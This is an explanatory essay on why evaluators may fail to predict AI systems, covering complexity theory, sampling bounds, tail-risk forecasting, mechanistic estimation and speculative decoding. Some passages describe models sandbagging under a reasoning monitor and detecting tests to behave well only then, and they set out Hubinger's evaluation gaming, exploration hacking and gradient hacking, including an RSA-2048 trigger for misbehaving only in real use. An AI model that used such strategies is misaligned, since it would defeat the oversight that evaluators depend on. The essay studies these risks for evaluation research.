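This is still diagonalisation, because the program that solves P must run the predictors to find a row that disagrees with them. But the construction covers every fast program, not just one evaluator, so an evaluator gains nothing by keeping its method secret. The system needs much more time than in Wilber's result. In Fortnow and Santhanam's version, predictors have T steps and the system has T^k, for some fixed k. The known results are weaker if predictors can use random numbers. In *Hierarchy Theorems for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam show that for every power d there is a problem that randomised programs can solve on average in polynomial time, but not within n^d steps.

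Goldreich and Wigderson's theorem also implies that a fast evaluator can predict the rate of "yes" answers very accurately, even though it can hardly do better than chance on any single answer. The theorem's limit on accuracy applies to a program that always answers "yes" and to one that always answers "no". In the 30-bit example, each is right less than about 50.1% of the time, so the share of "yes" answers must be within about 0.1 percentage points of 50%.

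### Unpredictable without a key

A system can also be unpredictable to an evaluator with far more computing time, if the evaluator lacks a secret key. A pseudorandom function is a function selected by such a key. No efficient observer without the key can tell its answers from coin tosses. For a small example, suppose that a system answers eight questions with 0 or 1, and that its key selects one of four rows:

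| Key | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who has the table but not the key can only guess the first two answers. Those two answers identify the row, and the evaluator can then predict the other six with certainty. Four keys are too few for this function to be pseudorandom. A 128-bit key would give about 3 × 10³⁸ rows, and an evaluator who tested a billion keys per second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Cryptographers know of no practical shortcut for well-designed functions, although nobody has proved that none exists. The system has the key, so it can answer almost instantly.

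An observer who has the key, or enough time to find it, sees no randomness. Goldreich (2012), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, therefore calls pseudorandomness "subjective to the observer". Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, give the example of a coin toss that decides which of two players goes first. It is fair if the player calling it relies on eyesight, but not if that player has sensors and a computer fast enough to calculate how the coin will land.

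Murty and colleagues apply this idea to AI evaluation. Their evaluator has black-box access to a model and must decide whether it is talking to the model or to a source of correct answers. A claim that the model has some ability then means only that a particular class of evaluators can't tell the difference. They conclude that spending on evaluation should rise with spending on models, although they leave it to later work to prove how much an evaluator needs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, two systems can behave differently on some inputs even though no efficient tester with black-box access can find such an input.

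### A predictor with the same time budget

Giving a general-purpose predictor as much time as its competitors doesn't guarantee that it will keep up with them. Suppose an environment produces an endless sequence of bits, and each predictor guesses them one by one. A predictor L dominates a class of predictors if, for every s in the class, L's probability of guessing the first n bits correctly is at least some fixed positive fraction of s's. The fraction may be tiny, but it can't shrink as n grows.

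No predictor that runs in O(f(n)) steps can dominate all the predictors that run in O(f(n)) steps. The proof for f(n) = 2ⁿ goes as follows:

1. Let g(n) be the number of times that 2 divides n, so g(16) = 4 and g(17) = 0. Choose an environment whose nth bit takes g(n) · 2ⁿ steps to compute and looks like a coin toss to any predictor with less time.
2. L takes at most c · 2ⁿ steps, for some constant c. Wherever g(n) is greater than c, it can only guess.
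3. A competitor takes (c + 1) · 2ⁿ steps. This is still O(2ⁿ), because the notation ignores constant factors. The competitor computes every bit where g(n) is at most c + 1 and guesses the rest.
4. At each position where g(n) = c + 1, the competitor is certain to be right, while L has a probability of one half. After k such positions, the competitor is 2^k times as likely as L to have guessed every bit correctly.

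If c = 3, these positions are 16, 48, 80 and so on. The first 320 bits contain ten of them, so by then the competitor is 1,024 times as likely to have a perfect record. The advantage keeps growing, so no fixed fraction is small enough. The same environment defeats every possible L without containing a copy of any of them.

The assumption in step 1 is too strong, because a larger alphabet lets a Turing machine speed up any long computation by a constant factor. It is enough to make the weaker assumption that bits at each level of difficulty can be computed in O(2ⁿ) steps and that every predictor has a level above which it can only guess.

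A predictor can fail to dominate and still predict well. With c = 3, L computes 15 bits in every 16 and guesses the other, so it is right about 96.9% of the time, compared with about 98.4% for the competitor. An evaluator who tolerates a few errors would hardly notice the difference.

With enough extra time, a predictor can dominate its competitors by running them side by side and averaging their forecasts, giving more weight to those with better records.

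### Computational irreducibility

A system may be so complicated that the quickest way to find out what it will do is to run it. Stephen Wolfram calls such systems computationally irreducible. To find the state of one after a million steps, we have to carry out all million steps or do an equivalent amount of computation. His main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, that all change together at each step. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next value for each of the eight possible patterns of these three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

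Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes. Class 1 rules settle into a fixed state, and class 2 rules produce repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 rules produce patterns that look random, and class 4 rules produce a mixture of order and apparent randomness. He conjectured from experiments that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible.

Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof of computational irreducibility for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110 (*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*). Rule 110 can emulate any computer, so predicting it from some starting rows is as hard as predicting any program. This doesn't show that it is hard to predict from a typical starting row. They also note in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that the concept is somewhat loose, because it isn't always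 clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer.

Israeli and Goldenfeld reply to Wolfram that physicists rarely need to know every detail. They group N neighbouring cells into a block, replace each block with a single symbol, which discards information, and look for a simpler rule that predicts the symbols. For every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and running the simpler rule for one step. They found such descriptions, which they call coarse-grainings, for 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their symmetric versions, and they don't know whether none exists or the search needed more computing power.

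Rule 146, in class 3, is one of Israeli and Goldenfeld's successes. A cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours form the pattern 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. They group the cells in threes and give a block the value 1 only if all three cells are 1.

For three neighbouring cells all to become 1, the five cells that determine them must all have been 1. If the first three of those five were 100, the next group of three would begin with 00, so it would have to be 001 to produce a 1. The last group would then begin with 01, and no pattern that begins with 01 produces a 1. Starting with 001 also fails, because the second group would begin with 01. So three 1s in a row can come only from five, five from seven, and seven from nine. After three steps, a block is therefore all 1s if and only if it and both its neighbours were all 1s at the start. This is rule 128, a simple class 1 rule,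 applied to blocks.

Rule 128 has a shortcut. Suppose a row contains 1,000 full blocks side by side, bordered on both sides by blocks that aren't full. The full stretch loses one block at each end every three steps, so it disappears after 1,500 steps. We can work this out by division, without running rule 146.

The forecast is exact but leaves out a lot. In a random starting row, one block in eight is full. That falls to one in 512 after three steps and one in 32,768 after six. The coarse forecast soon becomes "almost no full blocks", while the individual cells keep changing in a way that looks random.

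Israeli and Goldenfeld found an even less informative forecast for rule 110, the only one proven irreducible. The rule never produces the pattern 01010, so a description that records only whether a block contains that pattern is always 0 after the first step. They call this prediction trivial. They then imagine running rule 110 and rule 128 side by side as one system and recording only the part that follows rule 128, to show that an irreducible system can have a more interesting predictable part. In the longer paper they argue that nearly all cellular automata have a coarse description if the blocks are large enough.

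These results show that an irreducible system can be predictable at some level of detail. For most of these rules, Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse questions with easy answers. But they accepted any simplification that worked, whereas an evaluator usually has a particular question in mind, such as whether a system will cause harm. Their search doesn't show whether that question is also easy to answer.

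### What the evaluator cannot tell apart

More computing time doesn't help an evaluator that can't see what the system is reacting to. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a preprint from October, Mahran (2026) develops a mathematical theory of this limit. Every agent, whether a system or an evaluator, sorts inputs into groups whose members it can't tell apart. Mahran calls the set of groups the agent's partition. One partition refines another if it makes all the same distinctions, and perhaps more. The theory's one axiom is that an agent's output depends on its input only through what the agent perceives.

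It follows that anything an agent computes from its perceptions is the same for all inputs in a group. This is Mahran's Lemma 4, and it applies to an evaluator's forecasts and verdicts as well as to a system's replies. The main results concern what happens when a system and an evaluator make different distinctions:

- **Theorem 7:** If the system's partition refines the evaluator's, the system can imitate any agent whose behaviour depends only on what the evaluator can perceive. It can also pass every test that the evaluator can grade, as long as each input has an acceptable reply.
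- **Theorem 9:** If the system can't tell two inputs apart, and no reply is acceptable for both, then it fails on at least one of them when the evaluator tries both.

Mahran combines them in the echo test. The evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that it can't distinguish from that input. Suppose there are four prompts: a report in English dated 2024, the same report dated 2027, and undated Danish and Norwegian translations. The evaluator recognises all three languages but doesn't read dates, so the first two prompts look identical to it. Three systems might reply as follows:

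| Prompt | System that sees every difference | System that ignores dates | System that confuses Danish and Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 2024 | English, 2024 | English, 2024 | English, 2024 |
| English, 2027 | English, 2024 | English, 2024 | English, 2027 |
| Danish | Danish | Danish | Danish |
| Norwegian | Norwegian | Norwegian | Danish |

The system that confuses Danish and Norwegian has to give the same reply to both, so it fails on one. The other two systems pass on all four prompts with identical replies, although only one of them reads dates. A pass therefore shows that a system can make every distinction the evaluator makes, but not whether it can make finer ones, because a system that can may give the same replies. Mahran also proves that no other test this evaluator can grade would reveal more about which inputs a system can tell apart.

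Harder prompts don't change this as long as the evaluator ignores dates. Adding another copy of the same evaluator would not help. Adding one that reads dates would, even if it knew no languages, because the two together could tell all four prompts apart.

Suppose the evaluator does start reading dates. If the first system now returns the 2027 report when it receives one, the evaluator learns that the system can read dates. If the first system keeps returning the 2024 report, it fails exactly as the system that ignores dates does, and the evaluator can't tell whether the first system is hiding the ability or lacks it. Mahran concludes that a developer must assume a model is cooperating to argue from its behaviour alone that it lacks an ability.

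A detector that treats failure on the echo test as a sign of concealment would make things worse. If the evaluator tried every input, the detector would flag every system that failed the test without concealing anything, and would never flag one that perfectly imitated the evaluator's partition.

A real system would need more than fine distinctions to do this. It would have to know which differences the evaluator perceives and how the agent it is imitating would reply, and be able to compute those replies. Theorem 7 proves only that suitable replies exist. Mahran cites an experiment by Li, Phuong and Siegel in which language models underperformed on purpose while another model monitored their written reasoning. The monitor caught most of the successful attempts even when the models knew about it, approving 16–36% of them, compared with 2–6% when the models didn't know.

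The evaluator and the system may also each notice things that the other misses, so neither partition refines the other. The system that confuses Danish and Norwegian is an example, because it reads dates and the evaluator doesn't. Mahran expects this to be usual for agents built in different ways. Such a system can't pass the evaluator's full echo test, but the evaluator can't tell from the failure on the Norwegian report whether the system reads dates.

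Passing the echo test guarantees at least that a system can tell its inputs apart, but this is also of limited use for language models. A model that can repeat its prompt word for word can tell every prompt from every other in Mahran's sense, so it passes even if it understands nothing. Mahran acknowledges this and treats telling inputs apart as necessary for competence but not sufficient. The guarantee also requires the evaluator to try every input, which is impossible in practice. Random replies weaken it further, because a system that can't tell two inputs apart could pass on both by luck with a probability of up to one quarter. Five trials of each input would reduce this to less than one in a thousand.

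### Hard cases and ordinary inputs

These results do not show that trained language models are hard to predict on the inputs people normally give them. The theorems about guessing prove that some hard problem exists, and they average over all strings of a given length, nearly all of which are gibberish. Among inputs of 100 characters at eight bits each, only about one in 2³²⁵ consists entirely of lower-case letters and spaces. A fast program could be right on every one of these without exceeding Goldreich and Wigderson's bound, which allows an advantage over guessing of up to one in 2²⁶⁷.

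Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions to be hard to predict, whereas developers train language models on text full of regularities that an evaluator can also learn. Different models often learn similar things from such text. A language model could still contain a component that behaves like a pseudorandom function, or respond to a detail that its evaluators overlook. Finding out whether an evaluator can predict a particular model on ordinary prompts therefore requires measurement.

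## Estimating rates instead of exact outputs

An evaluator who can't predict a system's individual outputs can still estimate how often the system does something, such as refusing a request or writing insecure code. The evaluator runs the system on a sample of inputs, scores each output, and calculates the share that shows the behaviour. Estimating a rate can be easy even when predicting single outputs is hopeless, as with the share of "yes" answers to Goldreich and Wigderson's problem.

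### How many runs are enough

Suppose an evaluator draws n inputs at random, independently of each other, and runs the system once on each. Let p be the true rate of some behaviour and p̂ the share of runs that show it. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives

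n ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²) ≈ 1.84 / ε².

A margin of two percentage points (ε = 0.02) requires about 4,600 runs, and a margin of one point requires four times as many. The inequality holds for every p, but it is conservative. The usual bell-curve approximation gives about 2,400 runs for a two-point margin, even when p is 50%, the value that requires the most runs.

The formula doesn't depend on the system, so the same 4,600 runs are enough for a spelling checker and for a model far more capable than the evaluator, as long as the evaluator can run the system and score its outputs correctly. Each run of the more capable model takes more compute, and a weak evaluator may score its outputs wrongly. The contrarian program that defeats calibrated forecasts can't defeat this method, because to learn the estimate it would have to finish thousands of runs of itself within each run.

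A two-point margin is of little use for rare failures. If a system fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. A system with that failure rate would still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need three million runs without a failure.

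Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. At a failure rate of one in a million, even a service that receives a million queries a day would produce one harmful output a day on average.

### Where the test inputs come from

A sampled rate describes the inputs that the evaluator drew from. It applies to later use only if the later inputs come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of input in the same proportions, and the system behaves the same way during evaluation and in later use. "Input" here includes everything the system can react to, such as the date, the available tools and earlier messages in the conversation. An unchanged system can behave differently in later use only by reacting to a difference in its input.

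The possible error has a simple limit. Let d be the largest gap between the probabilities that the test distribution and the use distribution give to any set of inputs. Mathematicians call d the total variation distance. Then for every system,

|rate in tests − rate in use| ≤ d.

If d = 0, the two rates are equal no matter how capable or badly disposed the system is. If d is greater than 0, a system that fails only on the inputs that are more common in use reaches the limit.

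Suppose that 30% of real conversations mention a recent event but no test prompts do. A system that misbehaves in those conversations and no others fails in 0% of tests and 30% of uses, and three million clean test runs would not reveal the problem. Unlike a contrarian program, this system doesn't need the evaluator's forecast, because it only has to detect a recent event. It doesn't need a goal either, and a self-driving car that nobody has tested in snow can fail in the same way.

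Two imaginary models help show which tests are vulnerable. One is a lookup table that contains good answers to all the test questions and nothing else. It passes the test without having the ability being tested. An evaluator can expose it by drawing fresh questions after the model is finished. The other model checks whether an input belongs to a test, and if so sends it to a harmless component that writes the reply. Fresh questions expose this model if it recognises tests by their exact wording, but not if it recognises them by their style, because the fresh questions share that style.

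Small differences in inputs can have large effects in real models too. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models under test. They then estimated the probability that each version would get a harmful answer. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An evaluator who tested only the original would have greatly underestimated how likely a reworded version was to get a harmful answer.

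The tools around a model also affect the rate. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which the language model GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of security flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. These results can both be correct because the conditions were different. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a test set will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but that rate may not apply to attackers' tasks, which aren't drawn from test sets.

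Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. This is compatible with the rule of three, which gives an upper bound on how often a model fails under the conditions of the test. Their conclusion concerns what the model could do under any conditions, including methods that nobody has tried yet.

### Tests that a model might resist

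Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, sets out what an evaluator has to assume about a model's cooperation in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). He distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would try. He then sorts evaluations into four classes:

| What the evaluator does | What could make the result wrong |
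|---|---|
| Tests the model as it is | Evaluation gaming: the model recognises the test and chooses answers that mislead the evaluator |
| First trains the model on the task by rewarding successful attempts | Exploration hacking: the model never makes a successful attempt, so there is nothing to reward |
| First trains the model on examples from the same distribution as the test | Gradient hacking: the model influences how training changes it |
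| Studies the model's internals to understand how it works | Nobody yet knows how to check that the understanding is good enough |

Estimating a rate by sampling tests the model as it is, as most current evaluations do. Hubinger doesn't expect this to be reliable for more advanced systems. He argues that recognising real use can be easier than faking it, and uses an example from Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A model that misbehaves only after seeing the primes can check them with one multiplication. An evaluator can't put them in a test, so it may be unable to trigger the misbehaviour even with far more computing time than the model.

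In the example, this strategy would also limit how often the model could misbehave. Ordinary conversations don't contain proof that they are real either, so a model this cautious would behave well in nearly all of them. The measured rate would be right until someone factored the number. A model that accepted weaker evidence could misbehave more often, but the evaluator would have a better chance of reproducing that evidence. How well current models recognise tests has to be measured.

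Training the model before the test makes deliberate failure harder, because training should remove the habit of failing. Hubinger trusts training on examples most. He thinks it will probably remain reliable until models are well beyond human ability, since gradient hacking would require a model to predict in detail how training would change it. But people can't supply examples of tasks they can't do themselves. They may still be able to recognise success and reward it, so evaluators might choose reinforcement learning for these tasks even though it is open to exploration hacking.

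Neither kind of training helps much with estimating how often a model misbehaves by default. After an evaluator trains a model to attack a computer network, the model's success rate measures its ability to do so, not how often it would have attacked one unprompted. Hubinger therefore thinks that trustworthy alignment evaluations will require an understanding of the model's internals, but researchers don't yet know how to assess such an understanding.

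In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to publish assumptions like these and defend them to outside experts. The paper lists three for existing models: the developer has considered every way the model could cause harm, the test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. A test task is a good substitute only if a model that fails it must also fail the dangerous task, which may not hold if a model could do the damage without the skill being tested.

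Barnett and Thiergart think that developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because the testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting the model to cause harm. They might manage this by testing a version without safety training that the public can't access. Developers can't make the same comparison for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no person has found. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for a developer to stop. Barnett and Thiergart propose halting development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. Even without that rule, evaluators can use the list to check for ways a low measured rate could mislead them.

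### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

Even when test and use have the same distribution, a test may be too small to contain any failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures by measuring how close each query comes to causing one. They use its elicitation probability, which is the chance that a random output to that query shows the behaviour in question. Two queries might both get a refusal in a test, although one has a one in a thousand chance of getting a harmful answer and the other one in a billion. The method works as follows:

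1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate the share S of all queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through these ten points.
5. To forecast the highest score among n queries, extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert this back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

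Suppose the evaluator tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast might look like this:

| Number of queries | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |

The first two rows are within the range of the test, and the last two are forecasts. No test query had more than about a 0.06% chance of causing a failure, but the evaluator would expect one query in 100,000 to have at least a 6.6% chance.

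Jones and colleagues assume that the line is straight. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, shows that the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume it approaches the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two of Anthropic's Claude models and the models' base versions, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer to each request, to avoid sampling thousands of answers. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000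 others.

The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten. With 900 test requests and a forecast for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%, which is worse for safety because a low forecast gives false reassurance. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. They correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

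The method gave useful forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as the test contained. Jones and colleagues could test that many queries directly, and did so to check the forecasts. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. This is optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line across six factors of ten, twice the three they checked. They also assume that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution, so the method doesn't account for users who change their requests in response to the model.

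A later test found that the forecast can fail even when the distribution stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion uses would contain about a hundred. If these prompts score far higher than all the others, they can't be predicted from the ten highest test scores. The forecast therefore assumes both that the line stays nearly straight beyond the test and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures.

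Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this problem in real prompts that were labelled as toxic and came from a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven language models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although the second set was only eight times as large as the first.

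Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, measure the forecast's error, and adjust the model's weights to reduce it. In a game where users try to trick a model into revealing a password, this training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. A version that changed the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts.

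This is an unusual way to help a weak evaluator because it makes the system easier to predict without changing the evaluator's method. As with other training against a test, a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. The score in the password game covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a trained model with four billion weights and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training.

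### Making rare outputs more common

Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed answer because sampling takes so much compute. Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer with less compute. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it, sample answers from that version, and correct for the alteration. This is a form of importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events.

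Suppose the original model has a one in 10,000 chance of giving a certain harmful answer, and the unsafe version has a one in ten chance. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will contain the answer. The unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give it, so each of the 50 counts as 1/1,000 of a harmful answer. Together they count as 0.05 harmful answers, and dividing by the 500 samples gives the original model's probability, one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the evaluator would have only about a 5% chance of seeing the answer.

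Angell and colleagues tried this on 313 harmful requests and five models with safety training. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The ordinary samples also showed that checking a single answer can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

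The researchers then used their estimates for 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But the researchers split the requests at random, so both groups came from the same distribution, and the larger group was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a judge that can recognise harmful answers. If the original model fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely reproduces, the estimate may still be too low.

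### Calculating a rate from the weights

An evaluator who has a model's weights could in principle calculate an average without running the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is trying to develop methods for doing this. Its research is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced in 2025. According to the version in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), for every type of network and every level of precision there is a "mechanistic" method that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type.

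ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. In one of its examples, the task is to estimate the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling then gives an estimate of (520 − 480)/1,000 = 0.04.

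A mechanistic method might start by assuming that +1 and −1 are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. Checking 1,000 numbers then changes the estimate only for those numbers, so the new estimate of the average is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. This estimate is much better, because mathematicians have proved that the average approaches zero as the range grows. But if some hidden pattern made +1 more common, the method could be badly wrong. ARC's plan depends on finding such patterns and correcting for them.

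ARC's main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to each sum, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies MLPs with random weights and estimates a network's average output when its inputs are random numbers from a bell curve.

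The calculation is short for a single unit. Suppose it receives two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8. The sum of the results follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The average after ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling 10,000 inputs would give a typical error of about 0.006.

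In later layers, the sums no longer follow an exact bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore summarize the numbers' distribution with quantities called cumulants, which they pass from layer to layer. The first cumulants give the numbers' averages, how much they vary and how they vary together. Higher-order cumulants describe departures from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate for wide networks, but takes more computation.

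Wu and colleagues prove that their method needs on the order of n/ε² steps to reach a typical error of ε in a network with n units per layer, while sampling needs n²/ε², so their method is faster by a factor of about n in wide enough networks. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough ε and a fixed polynomial activation function, which excludes ReLU. In their experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the method's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four, for the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

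The advantage is especially clear for rare events. Wu and colleagues used a mechanistic method to estimate how often an output would exceed a threshold, with about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For events rarer than one in 5,695, an estimate from that many samples is worse than guessing zero. The mechanistic method had a typical relative error below 30% even for events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000. An evaluator using the rule of three would need about 1.7 million runs without the event to bound its rate that low.

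These networks are much smaller and simpler than language models. One with four hidden layers of 256 units has about 330,000 weights, while the smallest language model in Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments has 270 million. The networks' weights are also random, whereas training gives a language model's weights a structure that the method doesn't account for. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the result to part of the first step in a proof by induction, and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder. Also in 2026, ARC developed methods for averages of random products and launched a contest to improve its algorithms for random perceptrons.

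Real inputs are another obstacle, because nobody has a formula for what people will ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn this from samples. It reasons that training may have shaped a model to fool its evaluators, but nothing has shaped users' questions to do so. If this worked, a model couldn't defeat the estimate by recognising a test, because the evaluator would never run one. But the evaluator would still need a description of future inputs, and a sample of past conversations could leave out important ones.

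Even full access to a finished model may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code in a reasonable time than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights hid its workings in this way, an evaluator who studied them would learn no more than one who could only run the model. ARC therefore plans to record each new structure in a model as it forms during training. An outside evaluator who receives only the finished weights would not have that record.

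## Experiments on exact outputs: how often a small model matches a large one

Companies that run language models have a commercial reason to predict exact outputs, because correct guesses let a large model produce text faster. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them. Researchers publish how often the guesses pass, which directly measures how well a weaker evaluator predicts exact outputs. The small model does far less computation per token and performs worse on its own. The prompts are ordinary, and nobody designed the large model to be hard for the small one to predict.

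### How speculative decoding works

A language model normally runs once for every token it produces. Much of that time goes on moving the weights from memory to the processor, so a large model can check several proposed tokens in about the time it takes to produce one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, independently found a way to use this. One pass works as follows:

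1. A small draft model reads the text so far and proposes the next few tokens, say four.
2. The large model runs once and computes its own probabilities for each of the four places and for the one after them.
3. The program goes through the proposed tokens from left to right and accepts or rejects each one by comparing the two models' probabilities.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the large model's probabilities, adjusted as described below. If it accepts all four tokens, it draws a fifth from the large model.

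The comparison is simplest in greedy decoding, where each model always picks its most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The program then accepts a proposed token only if it is also the large model's most probable token, so the acceptance rate is the rate of exact matches.

With random sampling, suppose the large model gives a token x the probability p(x) and the draft model gives it q(x). The program accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). Averaged over everything the draft model might propose, this gives

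acceptance probability = Σ min(p(x), q(x)),

where the sum runs over all tokens. This is the overlap of the two distributions. If the large model gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" 60%, 30% and 10%, and the draft model gives them 40%, 50% and 10%, the overlap is 40 + 30 + 10 = 80%. The replacement comes from the tokens that the draft model underrated, which here means "yes". The final text therefore follows the large model's distribution exactly.

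This overlap is not the chance of guessing a token. If both models give two tokens 50% each, the overlap is 100%, but a guess made separately from the large model's draw would be right only half the time. Zeng and Zanette (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think*, separate the two sources of error by fixing the random draws in advance and using them to choose which tokens to propose. With an 8-billion-weight draft model and a 70-billion-weight target, this raised the average acceptance length from 4.4 to 7.3 tokens on one set of prompts and from 7.2 to 8.6 on another. Some of what the small model had failed to predict was therefore just the random draw. (The draft model in these tests proposes a branching tree of alternatives, so the figures don't convert into a rate per token.)

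### From one token to a hundred

Let α be the chance that the program accepts each proposed token and γ the number of tokens proposed. Leviathan and colleagues show that a pass then produces on average

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. At 80% acceptance with four drafted tokens, this is (1 − 0.8⁵)/0.2, or about 3.4 tokens. The large model runs less than a third as often as it otherwise would.

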